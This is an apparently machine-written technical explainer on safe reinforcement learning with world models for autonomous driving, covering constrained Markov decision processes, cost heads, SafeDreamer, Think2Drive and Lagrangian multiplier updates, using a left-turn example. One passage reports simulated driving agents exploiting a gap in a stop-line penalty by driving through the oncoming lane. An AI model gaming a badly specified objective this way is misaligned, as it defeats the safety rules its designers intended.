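# Safe reinforcement learning with world models for autonomous driving

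## Driving decisions, learned world models and safety costs

Safe reinforcement learning with world models is a family of methods for training the software that decides how an autonomous car moves. As in all reinforcement learning, the software learns by trial and error, but much of this happens inside a world model, which is a learned model that predicts future states, rewards and costs from the current situation and a proposed action. The cost is a number that records danger, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and designers keep it separate from the reward for making progress. Training searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost at or below a cost limit that people set beforehand.

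Much of the theory, many of the test results, and the vocabulary come from video games and simulated robots. One traffic situation is enough to introduce these terms.

### A left turn as a decision problem

A car is waiting at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic, without a green arrow. A van is approaching from 60 metres away with a gap behind it, and a stationary bus hides part of the far lane. Several times a second, the software must command the car to stay, creep forward or go.

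The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicles and the colour of the traffic light. The action is the command the software gives the car. For example, *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 15 actions, one for each combination of three accelerations and five steering values. The reward is a number that scores progress, such as 1 for clearing a junction. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the state to an action.

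A Markov decision process combines the possible states and actions, the reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the chosen action. The same action can lead to different next states because the van may brake or keep its speed. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the state contains. A still photograph is not enough because it doesn't show speed, and a van 60 metres away arrives in about seven seconds at 30 km/h but in about three at 70 km/h. The true state also includes a motorcycle behind the bus that none of the car's cameras can see. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such models fail, therefore describes the software as acting on an internal estimate, which it builds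 from its past observations and actions.

A good policy looks beyond the next reward to the sum of all later ones, with distant rewards counting for less. This sum is the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Because traffic is uncertain, training maximises the expected value of $G$, its average over the possible futures. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), which combines a world model with a cost limit, sets $\gamma$ to 0.997. At ten decisions a second, delaying a turn by four seconds still leaves 89 percent of its value, so the car loses little reward by waiting for the van. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the same delay would leave less than 2 percent, and training would strongly favour taking the gap over waiting.

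### Trial and error, and where it can happen

Reinforcement learning finds a policy without anyone specifying the right action for each state. At first the network's choices are close to random, so the car pulls out too early and crashes, or sits through one gap in traffic after another. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for this kind of learning, it noted that exploration is risky because a learner has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad.

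Reinforcement learning takes a very large number of attempts. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic in which the vehicles learned by driving among one another. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026), working towards a car for the Estonian city of Tartu, trained two smaller policies on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving.

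Training over those distances on public roads would be indefensible. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that American drivers cover about 800,000 km for each police-reported crash, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. At the national average rate, a car that drove 1.6 billion km would have about 2,000 police-reported crashes. About eleven people would die at the 2025 US death rate, which NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. A policy in training also drives much worse than the average person for much of that distance.

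### Learning with and without a world model

Simulation is the usual way to avoid the risks of training on real roads, and Sisask and colleagues trained their policies there without a world model. They used model-free training, which adjusts the policy directly from rewards. A model-free policy may learn to wait when a van is 60 metres away because going tended to end badly in training, but it never computes where the van will be in three seconds.

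In model-based learning, a world model takes the internal state and a proposed action and predicts the next state, reward and cost. A hand-built simulator makes similar predictions using rules that engineers write, whereas a world model learns from data. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a world model to choose behaviour. In planning, the car uses the model while driving to compare candidate sequences of actions before committing to one. In learning from imagination, the policy trains on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of future states that the world model generates, and it may never query the model on the road. With both methods, crashes can be simulated without injuring anyone, and one recorded approach to a junction can be the starting point for many imagined outcomes.

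Reinforcement learning can be online or offline, with or without a world model. In online learning, the policy being trained chooses actions in a simulator or on a road and learns from the results. In offline learning, it learns from a fixed set of recorded drives without trying any actions itself. Offline learning differs from imitation because the policy learns from rewards as well as the driver's choices, so it may pick better actions than those in the recordings.

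Training on recorded data avoids the danger of exploring, but Qu and colleagues warn that the resulting policy is still not safe by default. Drivers in the recordings turned left when the gap was wide enough, and hardly any pulled out two seconds ahead of a van. A network therefore has to extrapolate to estimate how that would go, and such estimates tend to be too high. The policy may then prefer an action that the data barely cover. A world model trained on the same recordings has just as few examples of that action to learn from.

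### Why danger has a number of its own

The simplest way to train a car to avoid collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward when it crashes. Suppose that turning safely through the junction gives a reward of 1, a collision gives −10 and staying put gives 0. Turning then has a higher expected reward than staying put whenever the chance of a collision is below one in eleven. To keep the car from making any turn with a risk above one in a million, the designer would need a penalty of about a million.

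*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that never leaves its parking space. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still outscore the parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply, and the sample predates most current systems. But any fixed crash penalty implies a tolerable crash rate, and a designer can set the penalty without calculating that rate.

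Raising the penalty for crashes can stop an agent from learning to drive. An agent that still drives badly crashes often, so under a heavy penalty its best option is never to move, and Knox and colleagues note that training can get stuck there. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, that a designer cannot calculate before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety.

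The alternative is to choose the acceptable collision rate directly. OpenAI explained this with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary training, the designer sets the fine and accepts whatever collision rate results. In constrained training, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is called a Lagrange multiplier. To adjust it, the algorithm has to count collisions separately from earnings, and that count is called the cost.

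Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general. In one of their examples, where the goal is to remove half of a neural network's connections, a search over fixed penalties took seven full training runs to get close to the target, while a constrained method can do so in one. They also argue that constraints help accountability, because raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest, while lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. They do not want every preference turned into a constraint. In driving, for example, comfort can stay in the reward, because a slightly jerky start can be a reasonable trade for a shorter wait.

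The meaning of a cost limit depends on how the cost is defined. In one driving test, Huang and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 whenever the car hit something or left the road. Qu and colleagues used a weighted combination of terms that include time to collision, closeness to other objects and lane departures. A left turn that clears a van by half a metre has zero cost under the first definition but a positive cost under the second. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the drive, an undiscounted cost limit of 0.01 per drive allows one collision per hundred drives. By comparison, an average American making ten-kilometre trips has a police-reported crash on roughly one trip in 80,000.

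Critics object that a designer can get a cost wrong as easily as a reward, so constraints only move the problem. A system built by Sisask and colleagues shows how such an error can occur, although it used penalties rather than constraints. It penalized the car for crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. A cost with the same gap would have been zero each time, so even the strictest limit would not have prevented these violations. Ray and colleagues reply that a rule against hitting people applies to every task, so a cost is easier to learn once and reuse than a reward. That is a fair argument for keeping costs and rewards separate, but it doesn't solve the problem of badly specified costs.

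### Simulators and benchmarks

Four test environments recur in this research:

- CARLA is a photorealistic driving simulator, detailed but relatively slow; the left-turn tasks of Qu and colleagues run on it.
- MetaDrive is a driving simulator that assembles varied road scenarios and has settings designed for developing safe policies.
- Safety-Gymnasium is a library of simulated robot tasks, mostly without traffic, in which a robot must reach goals and incurs cost for touching obstacles or entering hazard zones.
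- NAVSIM scores a planned path a few seconds long against recordings of real traffic.

### Checking the limit against predictions

At the junction, the software proposes several behaviours, and the world model predicts the states that follow each one, with a reward and a separate cost at every step. The software adds up the rewards and costs separately and accepts only behaviour whose total predicted cost is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.001. Going now has a predicted return of 0.95 and a predicted cost of 0.08, while waiting for the van to pass has a return of 0.85 and a cost of 0.0004. Going now has the higher return but exceeds the cost limit, so the car waits. Never turning would also satisfy the limit, at a cost of zero, just as a robot in Safety-Gymnasium can avoid costs by standing still, so the reward is needed to get the car across the junction eventually.

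When the world model is used to train a policy, the same test applies to the policy's average cost over many imagined rollouts instead of to one manoeuvre. For example, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a limit on the policy's expected total cost and uses an ensemble, a group of world models trained for the same job, to predict the outcomes of actions over a short horizon.

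The central difficulty is that the software checks the limit against predicted harm rather than actual harm. In SafeDreamer, the expected cost that must stay under the limit is an average over states that the learned model generates, and the real junction provides only the starting point. Ramirez and colleagues concede a related weakness of constrained learning in general, that a constraint which holds on the training data may fail on new data. If the model does not represent the motorcycle behind the bus, it can predict a cost close to zero for turning once the van has passed, and the turn is then within the limit.

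## How a learned model predicts traffic and danger

A prediction of how dangerous a left turn is can only be as accurate as the world model behind it. SafeDreamer and several driving systems use a recurrent state-space model, which first appeared in the 2019 system PlaNet. Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms for video games and simulated robots, builds on this model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* that the third version, DreamerV3, outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks without any change of settings.

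### The parts of a recurrent state-space model

A model that predicted every pixel of the next camera image would spend most of its capacity on sky, asphalt and buildings. A recurrent state-space model compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code instead. It has four parts:

- The sequence model keeps a memory of the drive so far. It computes this memory, the recurrent state $h_t$, from the previous memory, code and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
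- The encoder turns the new image $o_t$ and the memory into probabilities for the code, then draws the code $z_t$, or latent state, from them: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$.
- The dynamics predictor estimates the same probabilities from the memory alone, without the image: $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$.
- The output networks work from the pair $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$. A decoder reconstructs the image, a reward head predicts the reward and a cost head predicts the cost.

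Dreamer has no cost head, so Huang and colleagues added one for SafeDreamer. SafeDreamer's latent state has 48 variables, each with 48 possible values.

The memory holds information missing from the current image, such as the van's speed or a cyclist who rode behind the bus two seconds ago. The random draw is necessary because other drivers are unpredictable. *Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the recurrent state as mainly predicting the car's own motion, and the latent state as covering what other road users might do, such as brake suddenly.

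### One frame and one steering command

Suppose the camera records a frame with the van 60 metres away, and the policy proposes to steer left and accelerate. An imagined rollout then runs as follows:

1. The encoder combines the frame with the memory $h_1$ and draws a code $z_1$. The rollout uses no camera images after this one.
2. The sequence model combines $h_1$, $z_1$ and the steering command into a new memory, $h_2$, which reflects that the car has begun to turn.
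3. The dynamics predictor draws the next code, $\hat z_2$, from $h_2$. In one draw the van slows down, and in another it keeps its speed.
4. The reward head and the cost head each output a number for this imagined moment, for example a reward of 0.02 and a cost of 0.001.
5. The policy chooses the next command from $h_2$ and $\hat z_2$, and the procedure repeats from the second step.

Several steps later, the car may be across the van's lane while the van has kept its speed, and the cost head's output may have risen to 0.7. Other rollouts from the same frame end differently. The expected cost of the manoeuvre is the average total cost across the rollouts.

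Rollouts can run without the decoder, so they take little compute. Li, Jia and colleagues point out in *Think2Drive* (2024) that a network can run hundreds of them in parallel, whereas CARLA takes more than 40 seconds just to load a new route. But the rollouts are short: Huang and colleagues use 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds at ten steps a second, while the van may take seven seconds to arrive. A second network, the cost critic, has to estimate the total cost beyond the end of the rollout.

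### The training loss

The model learns from recorded sequences of images, actions, rewards and costs. Training adjusts all its parts together to reduce a single number, the loss. In SafeDreamer the loss adds five terms at every step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[ -\beta_o \ln p(o_t \mid s_t) - \beta_r \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \beta_c \ln p(c_t \mid s_t) + \alpha_p\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(q_t) \,\|\, p_t\big) + \alpha_q\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\big) \Big]$$

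The terms with $o_t$, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reconstruction, reward and cost terms. Each is small when the model gave a high probability to what the recording contains. For example, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The reconstruction term makes the latent state keep enough information to redraw the image, and the reward and cost terms make it keep the information needed to predict the reward and cost.

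The other two terms compare the encoder's probabilities $q_t$, which are computed using the image, with the dynamics predictor's probabilities $p_t$, which are computed without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum q \ln (q/p)$, is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", marks the side that training holds fixed while it adjusts the other.

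The term with weight $\alpha_p$ moves the predictor towards the encoder, which teaches the model how traffic behaves. If the image shows the van braking and the predictor gave braking a probability of one half, the term is about 0.7. The term with weight $\alpha_q$ moves the encoder towards the predictor, which discourages the encoder from including unpredictable detail such as moving leaves. It could also push the encoder to leave out the van, because an empty road is easier to predict. Huang and colleagues therefore give it a weight of 0.1, against 0.5 for the predictor's term. As another safeguard, Li and colleagues count any divergence below 1 as 1, so removing the last information from the code does not lower the loss.

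Reconstruction also counters that loss of information, but it favours large objects. In SafeDreamer, the reconstruction, reward and cost terms all have a weight of 1, but an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 12,288 numbers, while the cost is a single number. A distant motorcycle covers only a few pixels, so omitting it barely raises the reconstruction term.

### Learning to predict cost

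The cost head needs a cost label for every recorded step. A simulator generates these labels automatically, because the program that moves the vehicles also detects when they touch. For driving on real roads, engineers have to derive the labels from sensor logs or annotate the steps by hand.

Collisions are so rare that almost every label is zero. At one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, a car that averages 50 km/h and records ten steps a second would log about 580 million steps per crash, and a head that always output zero would be wrong on only one of them. Recorded drives also mostly end safely, which biases the world model's other predictions toward safe outcomes. Simulated training produces many more crashes, especially early on, but the imbalance remains. If one step in a thousand has a cost, a head that outputs a probability of 0.001 everywhere has an average loss of only about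 0.008, so learning which steps are dangerous can reduce the total loss by no more than that.

One remedy is to give unsafe steps more weight in the loss. Huang and colleagues tried several weights on two robot navigation tasks and found that higher ones may help reduce costs, though they advise tuning the weight for each environment. Weighting also inflates the predicted probability of danger. If unsafe steps get 100 times the weight, a head that would otherwise predict a base rate of 0.1 percent would predict about 9 percent, which matters when the designer compares predicted cost with a fixed limit.

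The cost critic has a further difficulty, because its targets range from zero to the accumulated cost of a long series of violations. SafeDreamer handles this with two techniques from DreamerV3. Symlog scaling compresses large numbers:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

A total cost of 1 becomes 0.69 and a total of 100 becomes 4.6, so a rare drive with a very high cost no longer overwhelms training. Two-hot encoding then replaces the target number with probabilities over fixed values from −20 to 20. If these values are one unit apart, a target of 0.69 becomes a weight of 0.31 on the value 0 and 0.69 on the value 1. The critic learns to output such probabilities, so it can represent a likely cost of zero and a possible crash separately instead of predicting one number in between.

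These techniques make training more stable, but they add no examples of collisions, and the conversion back to ordinary numbers can understate rare, severe outcomes. SafeDreamer's critic averages on the compressed scale and expands the result afterwards. If a state has a 1 percent chance of a total cost of 100 and otherwise no cost, the true expected cost is 1, but the compressed average is 0.046, which expands to 0.047. Even a critic that fitted its targets perfectly would output about a twentieth of the true value. The gap is smaller for a 1 percent chance of a single collision with a cost of 1, where the critic would output 0.007 instead of 0.01.

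The model can also overestimate cost. Huang and colleagues found that the estimated cost could be slightly above zero in a completely safe state, so with a limit of zero the planner might reject every manoeuvre. They set the limit to 2 for tasks with camera input. For tasks where the robot receives a short list of measurements, they calculated the cost from the reconstructed measurements instead of using the cost head, which allowed them to set the limit to zero.

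Their ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, suggest that the quality of the whole representation limits how well the cost head predicts danger, probably because the head cannot predict a collision with an object that the state leaves out. When they removed the reconstruction term in one Safety-Gymnasium task, the reward rose more slowly and the cost did not fall. In a version with more obstacles, a larger latent state reduced the cost more. Each finding comes from one task with a simulated robot, and neither experiment measured the cost head's accuracy directly.

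### What other world models predict

Reconstructing images is one way to keep the relevant objects in the state. The main alternatives differ in what they output, how much computation they need, and where a cost could come from.

An ensemble of Gaussian dynamics models works on a list of positions and speeds instead of images. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. MBPPO-Lag, a safe reinforcement learning method that Huang and colleagues tested for comparison, uses eight networks, each with four layers of 200 units. Together they have roughly a million weights, compared with 104 million parameters in Think2Drive. Because the positions are explicit, a simple distance rule can calculate the cost. But another system must first find every vehicle and measure its speed, and Huang and colleagues note that such methods are hard to adapt to camera input.

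Occupancy models divide the space around the car into cells and predict whether each will be filled or free. A planner can then check for collisions without a learned cost head, by testing whether the car's future outline overlaps a filled cell. *HanoiWorld* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews arguments that this format preserves three-dimensional structure, whereas generated camera images can look plausible but be geometrically inconsistent. Finer detail takes much more computation and memory, because halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions produces eight times as many.

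Video diffusion models generate future camera footage by starting from random noise and removing it in repeated passes through a large network. They can produce rare scenes in rich detail, but Tran and colleagues report problems with keeping the video consistent over time and making it follow the car's actions. The repeated passes also make these models slow. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes a faster design, Dreamer 4, which simulates complex object interactions in the video game Minecraft in real time. Video models also need a further network to recognise danger in the generated frames and produce a cost signal.

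Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict features, the numerical description that a vision network produces for an image, and never draw the image. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, measured how quickly such models can plan a drive. Each model received two seconds of front-camera images and predicted the features that would follow from each of 256 candidate paths over the next four seconds. The planner chose the path whose predicted features came closest to those of a goal image. On 100 recorded scenes from NAVSIM, using an A100 data-centre processor, the results were:

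| Model | Planning time per scene | Error in final position | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.7 s | 12.4 m | 48.3 |
| DINO-WM | 91.8 s | 3.9 m | 68.3 |
| JEPA-WM | 101.0 s | 4.0 m | 74.2 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 0.8 s | 4.2 m | 76.6 |

DINO-WM and JEPA-WM are slow because they predict a long feature vector for each of many small image patches. AD-E2E-JEPA adds a network that cuts the number of patches by a factor of 16 and the length of each vector from 1,024 to 256. Compression creates a risk of collapse, in which every image receives almost the same features and prediction becomes trivial. Zhu and colleagues counter this risk with an extra loss term that keeps the features spread out.

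A planning time of 0.8 seconds is a hundredfold improvement, but a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in that time. Considering 8,192 paths instead of 256 improves the driving score but takes 18.2 seconds. The driving scores also depend on a goal image that no car could have, the real frame recorded four seconds later. AD-E2E-JEPA has no cost head, and its planner measures only closeness to the goal. On the full set of 12,146 scenes, a version trained on more data scored 67.3, or 84.1 without NAVSIM's safety multipliers.

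A cost head might still work on features like AD-E2E-JEPA's, despite SafeDreamer's reconstruction result. SafeDreamer's encoder learns from scratch and depends on the reconstruction term for detail, while AD-E2E-JEPA starts from DINOv3, a vision network with extensive prior training. Tran and colleagues combine the two designs by placing a JEPA encoder in front of a recurrent state-space model.

### From simulator state to cameras

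In Think2Drive, Li and colleagues avoided the problem of perception by giving their world model privileged information, meaning exact data from the simulator that a real car would have to infer. The input, described in the paper's supplement, was an overhead map of 128 by 128 cells, with 34 layers for roads, vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and other features. Dynamic objects had four layers each to show their recent movement. From this map, a DreamerV3 model learned to predict the next state, the reward and whether the drive would end. The policy trained on imagined rollouts and chose among 30 combinations of throttle, brake and steering.

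Li and colleagues tested their driving policy on CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, whose routes are 7 to 10 km long with about 60 difficult situations each. Three changes to the training procedure helped. They took half of the training samples from the moments before a drive ended, where mistakes are concentrated. They started the policy on simple lane following and turns. Midway through training, they reset the policy to random weights but kept the world model, which removed habits that worked only in easy situations.

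After three days of training on one graphics processor, Think2Drive's policy completed 98.6 percent of the official test routes. A model-free policy with most of the same training aids completed 1 percent. Think2Drive's driving score was only 56.8 out of 100, because each violation multiplies the score by a factor below 1 and long routes offer many chances for violations. On short routes with one situation each, it completed 95 percent of left turns across oncoming traffic without a violation at junctions with traffic lights, and 79 percent at junctions without them. It still hit other vehicles 1.2 times per kilometre on these deliberately hazardous routes, compared with 8.4 times for the model-free policy. *CaRL* (2025), which reimplemented Think2Drive, notes that the original paper does not specify which version of the DreamerV3 code it used, so reproducing the system takes some guesswork.

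Raw2Drive replaced the privileged map with cameras and a motion sensor. Yang and colleagues first trained a privileged world model and policy much like Think2Drive's, then trained a second world model on sensor data to match the first. During training, they compared the two models' encoded scenes, recurrent states and latent states at every step, and adjusted the sensor model to reduce the differences. Both models received the same random draw during rollouts, because separate draws would have made them predict different futures. Only the sensor model and its policy ran during the test drives.

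The sensor model has a decoder that reconstructs the top-down map, but no reward head. In tests on ten routes, the full system scored 83.5. Removing the decoder lowered the score to 17.4, which agrees with SafeDreamer's finding on reconstruction. Adding a reward head to the sensor model lowered the score from 83.5 to 46.6. Yang and colleagues explain that two nearly identical camera frames can have opposite rewards, which prevents the head from learning a stable pattern, so they took rewards from the privileged model instead. A cost head trained on camera frames would face the same difficulty, because a collision changes the cost from 0 to 1 between two frames that look almost alike.

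On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, Raw2Drive completed 50 percent without a violation, compared with 35 percent for the best system trained by imitation and 85 percent for Think2Drive, which uses a privileged map. On the long routes of Leaderboard 2.0, Raw2Drive scored about 4 out of 100, and none of the imitation systems reached 1. Yang and colleagues regard the long routes as a poor measure because a crash that blocks the road ends the whole test. Raw2Drive trails Think2Drive partly because its sensor model had trouble reconstructing areas hidden from the cameras, such as the far side of the bus in the left-turn example. Raw2Drive's training relied on exact object positions and detailed maps, which Yang and colleagues suggest human annotators or perception software could supply for real roads.

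Think2Drive and Raw2Drive use the same reward design, a single sum that rewards safe speed and distance travelled and subtracts penalties for leaving the lane centre and for jerky steering. Neither system solves a constrained Markov decision process, which formalises maximising reward under a cost limit. The Think2Drive paper calls the steering penalty a "cost" but sets no separate limit on it. Danger affects training because the speed reward depends on the distance to other objects, and because a violation such as running a red light ends the drive early and forfeits later rewards.

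## How a constrained Markov decision process limits expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r(s,a)$ and discount factor $\gamma$ and adds a cost $c(s,a)$ for every step and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost. The standard form goes back to Eitan Altman's work in the 1990s.

Every policy $\pi$ then has an expected total reward and an expected total cost:

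$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The task is to find the policy with the highest reward among those that respect the limit:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Both averages are taken over the starting situations, the behaviour of other traffic and any random choices in the policy. The limit therefore applies to the average across drives, and a single drive can exceed it.

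Discounting makes late collisions count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.997 and the car makes ten decisions a second, a collision one minute into a drive adds only 0.16 to $J_C$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a common setting, it adds 0.002. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) avoided this problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* by limiting the undiscounted total, which is possible when every attempt has a fixed length.

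### A left turn with a limit on collisions

Suppose the car can turn ahead of the van or wait for it to pass. A collision has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, so the expected cost equals the probability of a collision. The limit on expected cost is 0.005 per turn.

| Choice | Reward | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 10 | 0.02 |
| Wait | 6 | 0.001 |

Always going at once exceeds the cost limit of 0.005, while a policy that always waits uses only a fifth of it. A policy can also choose between the two at random. If it goes at once with probability $p$, its expected reward is $6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $0.001 + 0.019p$. The expected cost stays within the limit as long as $p$ is at most $0.004/0.019$, or about 0.21. If the predicted probabilities are right, the best policy therefore goes at once about 21 percent of the time and has an expected reward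 of about 6.84.

The best policy is random because the limit falls between the costs of the two choices, and only a mixture of them meets it exactly. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 paper, proves that with one cost limit, there is an optimal policy that uses at most one more action than a policy without random choices. In a CMDP with thousands of traffic situations, the car would need to choose at random in at most one of them, between two actions.

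Even this randomness is uncomfortable on a road. Two identical cars facing identical vans could act differently, and after a crash nobody could point to anything in the scene that explained the decision to go. Whenever the car goes, the people in the van face a 2 percent risk, four times the limit, and the car's waiting on other occasions doesn't reduce it. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows how to compute a different kind of mixture, which picks one fixed rule at random at the start and keeps to it. In a fleet, 21 percent of the cars would always go and the others would always wait. The average risk would be the same, but the risk to other people would depend on which car they met.

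Removing the randomness after training can violate the limit. If the car always takes the more probable action, in this example it waits and gives up 0.84 of reward. But with a limit of 0.015, the best policy would go at once 74 percent of the time, so the car would always go, with a collision probability of 0.02. A better way to reduce randomness is to include gap length in the state. Real gaps differ in length, so the car can go in the widest ones, wait in the rest, and reach the limit with hardly any random choices.

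### From a limit to a price

A driving policy has far too many situations and weights for anyone to solve the problem by hand like this. The usual method uses the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ as a price on cost and combines the two totals in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For any given policy, consider the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, a larger $\lambda$ always lowers $L$ further, so there is no lowest value. If the policy respects the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, and $L$ is simply the reward. Choosing the policy with the best worst case is therefore the same as solving the original problem:

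$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda)$$

Training reverses the order by optimizing the policy for a given $\lambda$. Since $\lambda d$ is then a constant, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. Altman proves that, under appropriate conditions, reversing the order does not change the optimal value. The proof does not apply exactly to neural networks, which can represent only some of the possible policies.

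In the left turn, the expected reward minus the penalty is $10 - 0.02\lambda$ for going at once and $6 - 0.001\lambda$ for waiting. The two are equal when the multiplier $\lambda$ is $4/0.019$, or about 210. The car should always go if $\lambda$ is lower and always wait if it is higher. The multiplier also measures how fast the best expected reward rises as the limit is raised, so raising the limit by 0.001 would add about 0.21.

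### Three ways to adjust the multiplier

The simplest rule for adjusting $\lambda$ during training, gradient ascent, changes it in proportion to the gap between the measured cost and the limit:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

$K_I$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose training finds the best left-turn policy for each new $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 210, the car always goes, and its cost exceeds the limit by 0.015, which raises $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 210, the car always waits, and its cost is 0.004 under the limit, which lowers $\lambda$. Averaged over many updates, the car goes at once 21 percent of the time, which is the correct rate, but whenever training stops, the final policy either always goes or always waits.

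A neural network changes more gradually, but Stooke and colleagues still saw the cost swing around the limit, or overshoot it and settle slowly, in most Safety Gym tasks. Gradient ascent adjusts $\lambda$ based on the accumulated excess, so $\lambda$ is still low when the cost first rises and still high after the cost has fallen. A larger $K_I$ reduced the swings, but $\lambda$ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Ray and colleagues expect training to move from simulators to the real world because interactions with people are hard to simulate, and violations during training would then matter.

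The remedy that Stooke and colleagues proposed comes from control engineering. A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in industrial machinery, reacts to the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate of change. After each batch of attempts, their rule computes:

$$\Delta = J_C - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + \Delta), \qquad \partial = \max(0,\, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})$$

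$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

The integral term $I$ alone gives gradient ascent on $\lambda$. The proportional term reacts at once to the current excess over the limit, and the derivative term reacts to rising harm even before it reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 collisions per thousand turns, and the count holds steady at 4, then goes to 8 and then 6. If $I$ starts at 20 and the coefficients are 0.1 for the proportional term and 0.01 for the other two, $\lambda$ goes from 0.10 to 0.57 and back to 0.34. With the integral term alone, $\lambda$ would be 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24, so it would hardly respond to the jump and would still be rising as collisions fell.

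Huang and colleagues use these coefficients in the version of SafeDreamer that combines planning with a multiplier. In their appendix, the rule has $\partial$ instead of $\Delta$ inside the running sum. This is probably a misprint, because the sum could then never shrink, and it would not change while the cost held steady above the limit.

In four Safety Gym tasks, adding the proportional term reduced violations during training over a wide range of $K_I$. However, *Saute RL* (2022) compared several constrained methods and reported no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning.

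All these coefficients depend on the units of reward and cost. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by ten makes the correct $\lambda$ ten times larger, and they compensate by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. The units matter a lot in the left-turn example, where gradient ascent with $K_I$ at 0.01 and an excess of 0.015 would need 1.4 million updates for $\lambda$ to reach 210.

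The augmented Lagrangian, which Huang and colleagues use when SafeDreamer trains a policy on imagined rollouts, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. Training subtracts this amount from the reward:

$$\Psi = \lambda\Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \mu\Delta$$

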